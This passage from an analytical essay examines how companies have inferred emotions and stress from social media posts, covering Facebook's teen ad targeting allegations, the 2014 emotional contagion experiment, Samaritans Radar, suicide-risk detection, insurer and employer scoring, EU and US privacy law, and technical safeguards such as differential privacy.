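The company's internal messages are better evidence. Grassley (2025), a letter to Meta from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, quotes two exchanges between Facebook employees. In the first, an employee who had seen "young mothers and their emotional state" on a list of research topics worried about a "slippery slope" because there was "some level of [behavioral] targeting". In the second, employees discussed how to respond to *The Australian*. Joel Kaplan, then vice-president for global public policy, asked if it was right that they couldn't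 confirm that Facebook didn't target people based on insecurity or how they felt. Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately."

Sherman may have meant that Facebook did target people this way, that nobody had checked yet, or that advertisers could get a similar result with ordinary tools, for example by choosing users interested in dieting. Whichever he meant, Facebook was more confident in its public denial than he was, unless he learned more before Facebook published it.

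In September 2025, Grassley and two other senators described another document in a letter, which his office published as *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta's Emotional Targeting of Children*. The document is a draft presentation of a 2014 Facebook study of how 1,000 people aged 13 to 24 behaved emotionally on social media and what led them to share content from brands. One slide lists brands, agencies and sales staff among the intended audience. The senators think the document appears to contradict the 2017 denial. The contradiction is weak, because studying why young people share brands' content doesn't require a tool that picks out sad teenagers, but the study does show a commercial interest in young people's emotions.

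Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejected Wynn-Williams's testimony as "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". The details of its statement quoted in *Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China* (Ortutay, 2025) concern her allegations about China, not advertising. On emotional targeting, Grassley says, Meta has kept referring to its 2017 statement. In July 2025 it sent his staff some already public research on Instagram and teenage girls, and pointed them to its policy on requests for new targeting segments, updated after the article in *The Australian*. The senators say Meta has not questioned the accuracy of the internal messages.

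In March 2026, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) wrote that Meta had still not answered fully. They also quoted filings from a lawsuit over teenagers' addiction to social media, but those passages concern sex trafficking, time spent on the platforms and contact from strangers, not ads chosen by mood. In July, the Senate Judiciary Committee announced in *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) that Grassley was again asking for a full response about targeted ads. By then Wynn-Williams had sued Meta in federal court, but her allegations in that suit are not court findings.

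There is good evidence that Facebook studied young people's emotions and offered the results to at least one advertiser. The more serious claim, that it sold access to individual teenagers when they felt low, rests mainly on Wynn-Williams's account. Sherman's reply makes that account more believable, but none of the messages Grassley quoted describes an actual campaign. Nobody has published figures on how such ads affected the teenagers who saw them.

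### The emotional contagion experiment

Facebook's own researchers did publish the effects of an earlier project, in which they changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds for one week in January 2012. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether people's posts become happier or sadder when their friends' posts do.

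The researchers used LIWC to classify the friends' posts. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one word on LIWC's positive list and as negative if it contained at least one on the negative list, so a post could be both. Each time users in one group opened their feed, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. A second group lost negative posts in the same way. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar number of posts chosen at random. The groups needed separate controls because about 47% of posts were positive and only 22% were negative, so removing positive posts shortened the feed more.

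The researchers then ran LIWC on what the participants themselves wrote that week. These are the differences from the control groups, in percentage points:

| Posts removed from the feed | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

All four changes are in the direction that contagion predicts, and all are tiny. The participants wrote about 122 million words in total, an average of fewer than 200 each, so a fall of 0.10 percentage points means about one fewer positive word for every five or six people. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations. If word use was normally distributed, a random person who was shown fewer positive posts would have used a smaller share of positive words than a random person from the control group about 50.6% of the time.

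Because the experiment assigned people to groups at random, it shows that changing the feed changed what they wrote. The correlations between words and stress can't establish cause in this way. Random assignment also means that LIWC's mistakes with negation and irony probably affected both groups similarly. But Kramer and colleagues didn't ask anyone how they felt. Someone who sees fewer wedding announcements will type "congratulations" less often, but may be no sadder. The result could reflect a small change in mood, or people matching the tone or topic of what they read.

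Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects matter on a large platform, and estimated that even the one they found could amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That is a fair point about Facebook as a whole, but the effect on a typical user is still small, and a one-week experiment can't show whether such effects build up or fade.

Most of the public argument was about consent. The participants didn't know about the experiment and couldn't opt out. Kramer and colleagues wrote that everyone had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. Few ethics boards would accept such an agreement as consent for an ordinary psychology experiment, in which people learn what will happen and can refuse. Cornell University's ethics board decided it didn't need to review the project, on which Cornell's Hancock had worked, because Facebook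 had run the experiment and collected the data itself. The journal later published an expression of concern, saying the data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

Some ethicists defended the experiment. In *Misjudgements will drive social trials underground* (2014), a comment in *Nature*, Michelle Meyer and colleagues warned that the outcry could lead companies to do such research in secret. Facebook's software already decided which posts people saw without asking them, and no one knew how this affected them. They argued that if running an untested feed is acceptable, there is little reason to think testing one is worse.

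This argument works best when the company doesn't know which version is better for people. Here the researchers suspected that hiding happy posts might make some users feel worse, and they reported no attempt to exclude depressed people. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which suggests that little harm occurred, but a few vulnerable people could have been affected more, and the researchers didn't know the average effect in advance.

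*Unexpected expectations*, a study of readers' comments on news articles about the experiment, found basic disagreements about what Facebook is and what its relationship to its users should be. Someone who sees it as a commercial product may expect the company to test different versions, while someone who relies on it to hear from a sister abroad may feel that researchers have been hiding her sister's posts from her.

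Facebook introduced new rules for reviewing its research in October 2014, a few months after the outcry. The Australian analysis that leaked in 2017 presumably bypassed a version of that process.

### Samaritans Radar

That same October, the charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, the app that Rumbold and Wilson use to introduce their argument about public information. Once a subscriber connected a Twitter account, the app scanned the public tweets of everyone the subscriber followed for phrases such as "hate myself", "tired of being alone" and "need someone to talk to". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber the tweet, with advice on how to offer support.

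The app looked for phrases on a list and did not estimate anything as subtle as a PSS score. A list of phrases mostly catches people who say openly that they are in distress, so it is less invasive than a model that uses pronouns. But it has the same problems as any word list. "I hate myself for eating that whole cake" could trigger an alert, while a suicidal person's only tweet, "thanks for everything, all of you", would not.

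Samaritans argued that the tweets were already public and that the app merely helped people notice ones they might otherwise miss. Many of the people affected rejected this argument, which is close to Mainz's argument about inference. They had not agreed to take part, and the app didn't tell them when a follower subscribed or received an alert about them. A hostile follower could subscribe as easily as a friend. Some of the strongest objections came from people with mental health problems, who used Twitter to talk frankly with one another and said they would now have to stop or lock their accounts.

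The charity first let organisations opt out, and then individuals. To opt out, individuals had to know that the app existed and contact the charity, which is a strange thing to ask of someone who may be in crisis. More than a thousand people signed a petition asking Twitter to block the app. Samaritans suspended it on 7 November, nine days after the launch, apologised for any distress it had caused, and closed it permanently the following March.

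No published evaluation shows how many alerts were correct or whether any led to help. Nine days was too short to learn much about suicide, which is rare, but in that time the system frightened some of the people it was meant to protect. Andalibi and Buss's interviewees only imagined posting less if a platform inferred their emotions, but some Twitter users said they were already doing so.

### Facebook's search for suicide risk

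Facebook sent its warnings to a different recipient. It had long let users report a friend's worrying post, and in 2017 it began using software to find such posts without a report. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (2018), by Catherine Card, then a manager at the company, describes the process.

Facebook trained its program on reviewers' past judgements of many posts that users had reported. An early version relied too much on individual words and confused real danger with complaints that homework made someone want to die. The later version also used the time of day, the day of the week and the comments under a post, since friends who write "Are you OK?" or "Can I help?" have noticed something. The program scored each post and sent those above a threshold to human reviewers. A reviewer could show the writer a list of helplines and suggest contacting a friend. If the danger seemed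 imminent, the reviewer could call the emergency services.

These judgements were proxy labels because they recorded what worried a reviewer, not what later happened to the writer. Both the program and a reviewer could miss someone who gave no sign in writing.

Facebook has said more about the number of interventions than about the system's accuracy. In November 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the previous year. That number doesn't show how many of them were in danger, how many would have got help anyway because a friend was worried, or how many people the system missed. In *Ethics, Transparency, and Public Health*, an article about Facebook's suicide prevention work, Barnett and Torous (2019) argue that a company doing something so close to medical screening should share its results with outside researchers.

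When dangerous posts are rare, even a small error rate can make most of a program's warnings false. Suppose that 100 in every million posts come from someone in immediate danger, and that a program catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 harmless posts along with the 90 dangerous ones, so more than 99% of its warnings would be false. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Facebook needed human reviewers before calling anyone.

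Reviewers can also be wrong, and their mistakes may send police to someone's home. *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018), by the *New York Times* reporter Natasha Singer, describes a police report from Ohio. An officer responding to a call from Facebook found a woman who said she wasn't thinking of killing herself, but he told her she had to go to hospital anyway. She may have been hiding the truth, and the officer may have saved her life, but neither Facebook nor the police had a simple way to find out.

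When Facebook extended the system to most of the world in November 2017, it left out the European Union, where data protection law is stricter. In 2020 it introduced a narrower version there, which could find posts about suicide and self-harm and remove them or make them less visible. Facebook did not use this version to flag people to its reviewers for possible referral to local services, which might have brought help or an unwanted visit.

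### Insurers and employers

Admiral, a British car insurer, made the clearest attempt to price insurance from the wording of posts. In November 2016, it planned to offer first-time drivers a discount based partly on their Facebook activity. Its software would look for signs of a careful personality, such as lists, short and concrete sentences, and arrangements to meet friends at an exact time. Frequent exclamation marks, or the use of "always" or "never" instead of "maybe", could count as signs of overconfidence.

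Facebook blocked Admiral's scheme just before it was due to start, because its rules barred companies from using its data to decide eligibility. Admiral had promised only discounts, not higher prices, and drivers would have had to agree to take part. But if people who write in lists get a discount, everyone else pays more than those people do. Because the scheme never ran, Admiral could not show whether drivers who used fewer exclamation marks had fewer accidents.

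In 2018, the American start-up Predictim offered parents who were hiring a babysitter a risk rating based on the candidate's social media posts, including a score for disrespect or a "bad attitude". Babysitters had to consent, but one who refused might lose the job. After the *Washington Post* reported on the service, Facebook and Twitter restricted the company's access to their data, and Predictim halted its launch.

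CNBC reported in February 2024 that companies including Walmart, Delta and Starbucks used software from a firm called Aware to analyse staff messages on services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. The software can track how sentiment changes among groups of employees, for example after a new policy. Aware said this tool didn't identify individuals, although a separate one could in cases such as threats. This is a confirmed use of emotional inference at work, but it tracks general sentiment in internal messages, not stress in social media posts.

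There is no confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of an employer, insurer or advertiser giving named people a stress score based on their social media posts. This is limited reassurance, because a company that did this would have little reason to announce it and Leah would have little chance of noticing. The two best-known attempts to sell personal judgements based on posts failed early because the platforms cut off access, not because anybody showed that the judgements were wrong.

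### Advertising based on chats

A chatbot can be a better source of information about stress than a Facebook page, since people often tell it directly what is worrying them. In October 2025, Meta announced that from December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the content and ads they see on its platforms. It said it would not base ads on conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and several other sensitive topics.

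OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. It said the ads would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics, or be shown to users it believed were under 18. It also said it would keep conversations private from advertisers and not sell them users' data.

Meta's promise concerns which topics it uses to select ads, while OpenAI's concerns where ads can appear. Both depend on how software classifies a conversation. "My doctor says I'm burnt out" is plainly about health, but "three deadlines and no sleep" could count as a conversation about work, and an ad for a weekend break might follow it. The system could show that ad to a stressed person without inferring stress. Neither company explained in its announcement how it would treat such a message, and neither announcement is evidence that the company scores users' stress.

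### Can weak predictions sell things?

Admiral and Predictim did not get far enough to show whether their predictions were useful. The best-known evidence that such inferences can make money is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues. Sandra Matz also co-wrote the later study in which language models inferred personality from Facebook posts.

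Matz and colleagues targeted ads using personality inferred from Facebook "likes", rather than stress inferred from posts. They knew from earlier data which likes were more common among people who scored high or low on a trait. Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by interest, so the researchers could reach a mostly extraverted or mostly introverted audience without knowing anything about its individual members. They then wrote ads to suit each type. For a beauty retailer, the extraverted version showed a woman dancing in a crowd, and the introverted version included the line "beauty doesn't have to shout".

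| Product | Trait | People reached | Result for matched ads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty shop | Extraversion | 3,129,993 | 1.54 times the odds of a purchase |
| Crossword app | Openness | 84,176 | 1.38 times the odds of a click, 1.31 times the odds of an installation |
| Puzzle game | Introversion | 534,250 | 1.3 times the odds of a click, 1.2 times the odds of an installation |

The first two campaigns compared their ads with ads written for the opposite type. The third used the game's standard ad as the comparison, which is closer to the choice a real advertiser faces.

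The beauty campaign led to only 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people who saw it, so the 54% increase amounted to few extra sales. If the matched and mismatched groups were the same size, matching produced roughly one extra purchase for every 19,000 people. That could still be worthwhile, since a matched ad costs little more to show than a mismatched one.

The results may not be due to personality, though. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, point out that Matz and colleagues didn't assign people to ads at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software decides who within that audience sees each ad, favoring the people it predicts are most likely to respond. Suppose the dancing ad appealed to students, so the software showed it mostly to students in the extraverted audience,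 and they happened to be keen shoppers. The matched ad would then produce more sales even if extraversion had no effect.

Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. Each beauty ad did better with the audience it was written for. If Facebook had just found better customers for one of the ads, that ad should have done better with both audiences. This makes a simple version of the objection less convincing but doesn't rule the objection out, because the software could have chosen differently within each audience. It is reasonable to think that matching had some effect, but its size is uncertain.

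Even a solid result for personality wouldn't show that stress is a useful basis for ads. Extraversion changes little from week to week, so an advertiser can use an old prediction, but a period of stress may end before the ad appears. It also isn't obvious what stressed people buy more of. A direct test would estimate stress for a large group of users, then randomly show each one either an ad designed for stressed people or an ordinary ad. If the special ad did better than the ordinary one only among users with high predicted stress, the prediction would have commercial value, even if it was often wrong about individual users.

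## What do the law and technical safeguards prevent?

Suppose Leah makes her Facebook posts public. A company collects them, estimates her stress and sells the score, first to an advertiser and then to an employer who is considering her for a job. If she lives in the European Union, data protection law probably forbids both sales unless she explicitly agrees. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work probably doesn't apply, because the company used text. If she lives in the United States, whether the sales are legal depends largely on which state she lives in.

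### Is a stress score health data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identifiable person, whether or not that person supplied it. In a 2017 case about an exam candidate, the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments can be personal data, so the GDPR covers Leah's score.

The score is less certain to get the stronger protection given to special category data. Article 9 bans processing health data, and data on matters such as religion and sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Article 4(15) defines health data as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status.

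The Court has not ruled on a stress score. The definition refers to health status, including mental health, and doesn't require a disease. That weakens the argument a company could make that stress isn't an illness and that even the PSS has no diagnostic cut-off. A company that sold its score as a warning of burnout would also find it hard to deny that the score concerned health.

Three rulings make the argument for protection stronger:

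| Case | What happened | What the Court held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C-184/20 (2022) | Lithuanian law required declarations of interests, including partners' names, to appear online | Data that reveal a sensitive matter only indirectly, by deduction, still count |
| C-252/21 (2023) | Meta collected data on its users' visits to other websites and apps | Article 9 applies even if the information revealed is wrong or the company wasn't looking for it |
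| C-21/23 (2024) | A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon | Customers' orders are health data even if it is only probable that the medicine is for the customer |

If stress is a matter of health, an inferred stress score counts as health data under the first ruling, and a wrong score counts under the second. The third ruling covers uncertain inferences, but the Court set no minimum probability. An order for a medicine is a fairly strong clue to the buyer's health, while a stress score is a much weaker clue to Leah's. The company could therefore argue that her score reveals nothing about her health, though it would be telling its customers the opposite.

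The Court's reasoning has no obvious limit. If years of ordinary posts can reveal stress, perhaps all of them are health data, even for a company that never scores anyone. The lack of a limit is a problem for the law, but it doesn't help a company that has calculated a stress score.

### Public posts and the exceptions

One exception in Article 9 covers data that people have "manifestly made public". In the Meta case, the Court said that users do this on a website only if they explicitly choose to make the information available to an unlimited number of people. Leah made that choice about her posts, but not about an estimate of her stress.

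A case brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems (C-446/21, 2024) suggests that the exception is narrow. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. The Court held that this didn't allow Facebook to use other data about his orientation, gathered from outside the platform, to personalise ads. Leah's argument is stronger than his in one way, because she never said she was stressed. If she had posted "I'm so stressed", the company could rely on the exception for that statement, but probably not for a score based on her pronouns.

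The company could also ask for Leah's explicit consent. If the score is health data, the company can't lawfully process it without that consent or another exception. If a court decided that stress wasn't a health matter, the company would still need a legal basis, would normally have to tell Leah that it held her data, and would have to stop using it for direct marketing if she objected.

The law is harder to enforce against companies with no European office. In 2022, Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from public photographs, €20 million. Clearview claimed that EU law didn't apply to it, and France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying. A stress-scoring company outside Europe could make the same claim and not comply, and Leah might never learn that it existed.

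### The reform that nearly excluded inferences

A draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, leaked in November 2025. It would have limited special category data to information that "directly reveals" a sensitive matter. PYMNTS reported that the draft excluded anything learned through an "intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction". Leah's score would have remained personal data but lost the protection of Article 9. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) gave the example of a courier company that notices an employee's regular lunchtime visits to a clinic and infers an illness. Under the draft, the company could have kept that inference on file for decisions about promotion.

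The Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal, according to Mondaq's *EU digital omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that the chair of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said she was "quite relieved".

The rest of the GDPR reform is not yet law. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They must negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

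The campaign group noyb, which Schrems founded, argues in *AI* (2026) that the member states' version creates "massive loopholes for AI". The Commission's proposal would add an exception that lets companies process special category data while developing and operating AI systems, but they would have to try to keep such data out and stop it from affecting the system's output. A company whose product is a stress score could hardly meet those conditions, but the wording may change.

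### Choosing ads by stress

Article 26(3) of a second EU law, the Digital Services Act, forbids online platforms to show ads based on profiling that uses special category data. Profiling here means automated processing that evaluates something personal about someone, such as their health or behaviour. If stress counts as health, Facebook can't use Leah's score to choose her ads, even if she consents. Article 28 forbids ads based on profiling with any personal data when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. In the EU, that rule would now protect most of the high-school students in the document that leaked from Facebook in 2017.

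The ban has already affected inferences from group membership. LinkedIn let advertisers target users by the LinkedIn groups they belonged to, which can suggest their politics or health. After campaigners complained and the Commission asked for information, LinkedIn removed the option for European users in June 2024.

But the ban applies only to online platforms, and small ones are exempt. If a shop buys Leah's score and emails her an offer, only the GDPR restricts this. The ban also doesn't cover ads timed to a whole group's average mood, because they don't involve profiling anyone.

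A platform's own software could also find stressed people without calculating a stress score. If it detects that users who post late at night and write "exhausted" tend to click on an ad for sleeping aids, it will show them the ad more often. Under the Meta ruling, it doesn't matter whether anyone intended to use health data, but a regulator would have to show that the software relied on such data.

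### Typing rhythm and typed words

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* extend the ban to recruitment, so it might seem to protect Leah from the employer.

The guidelines limit the ban in Article 5(1)(f) to systems that use biometric data, meaning data obtained by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The ban's own wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the limit appears in the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system". The ban therefore stops an employer from using software that infers distress from the rhythm of an employee's typing, but not software that infers it from the words she typed.

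The guidelines' example of permitted text analysis is software that assesses the tone of an article. Judging a job applicant's state of mind from text is quite different, but the same reasoning applies because neither uses biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, also concludes that inferences from written text fall outside the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court could read the ban more literally, but that seems unlikely because the Act's explanation of the ban also refers to biometric data.

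The limit is hard to justify by the ban's purpose. The Act's stated concerns, that emotion recognition is unreliable and that workers have little power to refuse it, also apply to a stress score based on posts. Under the guidelines, the medical and safety exception doesn't cover general stress monitoring, so an employer can't use it to justify measuring stress from workers' voices.

Another ban in the same article, Article 5(1)(c) on social scoring, might fit Leah's case better. It covers AI systems that evaluate people over time using their social behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted" personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The ban arguably covers a model that scores people on years of posts to friends if an employer uses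 the score to reject or dismiss them. No court has tested this argument, and an employer would reply that coping with pressure is relevant to the job.

### What else applies to hiring in the EU

The AI Act also classifies some legal uses as high-risk and attaches extra duties to them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include systems for evaluating job candidates and placing targeted job advertisements in this category. The input doesn't have to be biometric. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, one of the draft's examples is a tool that ranks candidates on data including "social and emotional competencies".

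The employer couldn't avoid the high-risk classification just by having a manager make the final decision. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a system can still be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) notes that some systems with minor roles are exempt, but not those that profile people.

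A high-risk system must have documented accuracy, risk controls, records and human oversight, and employers must tell applicants that they are using it. These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027, because a 2026 amendment postponed them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, timeline updated October 2026). Even then, they might not stop a weak stress model, since a seller could document a correlation of .31 and find a buyer who thought it good enough.

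Until then, the GDPR gives Leah most of her protection. Besides Article 9, it includes a general ban on decisions that significantly affect someone and are made solely by automated means, unless the person explicitly consents, a statute authorises the decision or a contract requires it. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies on it heavily. A scoring company therefore can't avoid the rule just because a manager makes the final decision, if that manager nearly always follows its scores.

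Consent is a poor way around these rules in hiring. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and an applicant who thinks she won't get the job if she refuses isn't consenting freely.

Regulators have also acted against emotional inference without treating it as special category data. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data. The authority still found that the bank had broken the GDPR, and stressed that employees needed separate consideration because of their subordinate position.

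### Washington and California

The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, health insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It doesn't cover a company that scores public posts. Some states have filled part of this gap.

Washington's My Health My Data Act has applied to most companies since March 2024. Its definition of consumer health data covers information about mental health that a company derives from non-health information, including by "algorithms or machine learning". The state's attorney general gives the example of a shop that calculated a "pregnancy prediction score" from customers' purchases. A stress score based on pronoun use seems to fit the definition at least as well.

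Under this law, a company needs consent to collect health data for a purpose the customer hasn't requested, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it. Residents can sue. But the law excludes publicly available information, which probably includes Leah's posts. It isn't settled whether the exclusion covers a score based only on public posts. The better reading is that it doesn't, because Leah never published the score.

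The law also excludes people acting in an employment context, so it may not apply to the employer who uses Leah's score. The scoring company might still need her authorisation to sell the score, because she wrote the posts as a private person.

California's Consumer Privacy Act treats inferences as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, including their "psychological trends". In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see the inferences a company holds about them, even those it drew from public information. People can also tell the company not to sell these inferences. Unlike Washington's law, California's covers employees and job applicants.

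Californians can have a stress score deleted without knowing which data broker holds it. Under state law, a company is a data broker if it sells data about people it has no direct relationship with. Since August 2026, brokers have had to process deletion requests that residents submit through a single state website, including requests to delete inferences. This helps only people who make a request, and it doesn't cover information they made public themselves.

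California's rules on automated decisions take effect for existing systems on 1 January 2027. They will require employers to warn applicants before using software that replaces or largely replaces human judgement in hiring, and in many cases to offer an alternative or an appeal. The rules will not cover employers whose managers actually weigh the software's score against other evidence.

### Federal enforcement

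Federal regulators have mostly relied on older, more general laws, such as the one that lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023, the FTC accused the online therapy company BetterHelp of sharing customers' email addresses and answers about their mental health with companies including Facebook for advertising, despite promising to keep them private. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million.

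A case against Gravy Analytics, a location data company, is closer to Leah's. The FTC alleged that the company had unfairly sold sensitive inferences, including some about people's medical decisions, based on where their phones had been. The FTC's final order, in January 2025, restricted the company's use of such data. This suggests that selling an inference can be illegal even if the company made no promise about it. But location data can show that someone was in a clinic, which is much stronger evidence than how often they write "I". Neither case involved estimates based on the wording of posts.

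For hiring, the Fair Credit Reporting Act may be more useful. It applies when a company sells an employer a report on someone's character or personal characteristics. The employer must get the applicant's permission, and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She can dispute mistakes. In 2012, the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had broken this law by selling recruiters profiles compiled partly from social networks.

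The law doesn't apply if the employer produces the score itself, for example by pasting Leah's posts into a chatbot, but disability law might. It bars employers from giving applicants a medical examination before offering them a job. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a psychological test designed partly to diagnose mental illness was a medical examination, even though the employer used it to measure personality. Leah's argument is weaker because a stress model isn't designed to diagnose anything and she takes no test.

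In a state without a law like Washington's or California's, an advertiser that scored public posts for its own use and made no promises to anyone would quite possibly break no specific rule.

### Limiting access to posts

Technical measures can prevent some inferences that the law doesn't cover. The most direct measure is to withhold the posts, as Facebook did when it blocked Admiral's insurance scheme.

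This works against companies that need a platform's cooperation, but less well against those that copy public pages. In 2024, a federal judge in California ruled in Meta's case against the data-collection company Bright Data that the terms of Facebook and Instagram didn't prohibit collecting public data while logged out. Leah can stop most such copying by limiting her posts to friends, but the platform can still analyse them.

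### Analysis on the user's own phone

If Leah wants feedback on her own stress, a program on her phone can analyse her posts without sending them to a company. In *Menta*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to classify social media posts for signs of stress, depression and suicidality, and ran it on an iPhone 15 Pro Max using about 3 GB of memory. Across six tasks, it performed 15.2% better on average than the best small models without such training. The model classifies posts, which is easier than estimating the PSS scores of the people who wrote them.

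In *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction*, Soyebo, Donawa and colleagues (2026) predicted the daily stress that 16 people reported on a scale of 1 to 5. Their models ran on Apple devices and used steps, heart rate, sleep and reported mood instead of posts. The smallest model took less than half a second per prediction. With summarised data, its average error was 0.51 points, compared with about 0.50 for the best models trained on the participants' data.

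The result shows that the analysis can run on a phone, but it is weak evidence that the analysis can distinguish a stressful day from an ordinary one. The prompt described 3 as a normal score. If most answers were 3, a program that always output 3 would also have a small error, and the researchers don't list such a program among their comparison models.

On-device analysis protects the data only if the app keeps both the posts and the stress score on the phone. It doesn't stop other people from running the same small model on their own phones. A manager can use it on an applicant's public posts, and no company will have a record of it.

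Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from heart rate is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result. Oddly, an app that inferred mood from posts and sold the results to advertisers would not be high-risk on that ground, because it uses no biometric data.

### Consent for each purpose

Asking about each use separately lets Leah accept private feedback and refuse advertising, which would match what people want better than one general question. Monteiro and colleagues found that some participants wanted wrong inferences corrected or removed, while others didn't mind accurate inferences but wanted to restrict who could use them. Users would therefore need controls over whether a company makes an inference, keeps it and passes it on.

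The design of a consent request affects how many people agree to it. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues tested consent notices on 40 people as they browsed the web. Removing the "reject" option from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small and the notices concerned website tracking, but the result suggests that many people who agree to a general request would refuse parts of it if those parts were listed separately.

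Consent also restrains only companies that ask for it. A company that copies public posts has no reason to show Leah a form.

### Group averages

A university that wants to know which departments are under strain can publish average scores and hide the results of any group with fewer than, say, five people. Readers then cannot see a single person's score, but they may be able to work it out by comparing two reports.

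Suppose a team of ten has an average stress score of 18. Leah leaves, nobody else's score changes, and the next report gives an average of 17 for the remaining nine. The total fell from 180 to 153, so Leah's score must have been 27, even though both groups were well above the minimum size.

Adding random noise to each average can prevent this. Differential privacy is a method for deciding how much noise is needed. On the PSS, which runs from 0 to 40, one person can change the average of *n* people by at most 40/*n* points. The usual method adds noise with an average size of:

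40 / (*n* × ε)

The publisher chooses the number ε, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 1, the noise averages 4 points for a team of ten and 0.04 points for a college of 1,000. This noise barely changes the college's result but makes the team's too inaccurate to be much use, which is a good reason not to publish stress scores for small teams at all.

Minimum group sizes can fail in advertising too. In *Unique on Facebook* (2021), González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues tried to show ads to a single person by combining many of that person's interests. They ran 21 campaigns aimed at three of the researchers, and in nine of them the ad reached only its target. A platform that hides individual stress scores but lets advertisers combine "stressed" with twenty other interests may still let them reach Leah alone.

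### Rewriting and deleting posts

Leah could also change the text. *Beyond PII*, the study in which people struggled to predict what a language model could infer, also asked its 240 participants to rewrite texts to stop a model from inferring a personal attribute. They succeeded in only 28% of cases. Paraphrasing was the most common approach and the least effective. Making details more general or ambiguous worked better. ChatGPT's rewrites blocked more inferences than the participants' did, while a tool designed to remove personal details blocked fewer.

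These tests didn't measure stress. Replacing "the night shift at St Mary's" with "work" hides where Leah works, but "I'm so tired after work" still contains "I", "so" and "tired". Monteiro and colleagues note that removing identifying details can't fully prevent inferences, because many details that are harmless alone can reveal something together.

Deleting a few posts helps even less against a model that counts words. Suppose Leah has written 29,000 words, 5% of which are "I", "me" or "my". She deletes her 20 most miserable posts, which contain 480 words and use those pronouns three times as often as usual. That removes 72 of the 1,450 pronouns and lowers their share of her words from 5% to 4.8%. To bring it down to 4%, she would have to delete about 110 posts with as high a share of these pronouns as those 20. Her use of "really", "not" and "we" might hardly change.

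Deletion works against a reader who is looking for plain statements of stress. If Leah removes "I can't cope any more" from her page, a recruiter who skims it may not infer that she is stressed. Removing it could also change a language model's estimate if the model reads only her recent posts and relies on that sentence.

A program could rewrite everything Leah posts, replacing "I'm really not sleeping" with "Sleep has been poor". This might remove many of the signs a word-count model uses, though nobody has tested it against PSS scores. But her posts would no longer sound like her, and a company that had already copied the originals could still use them.
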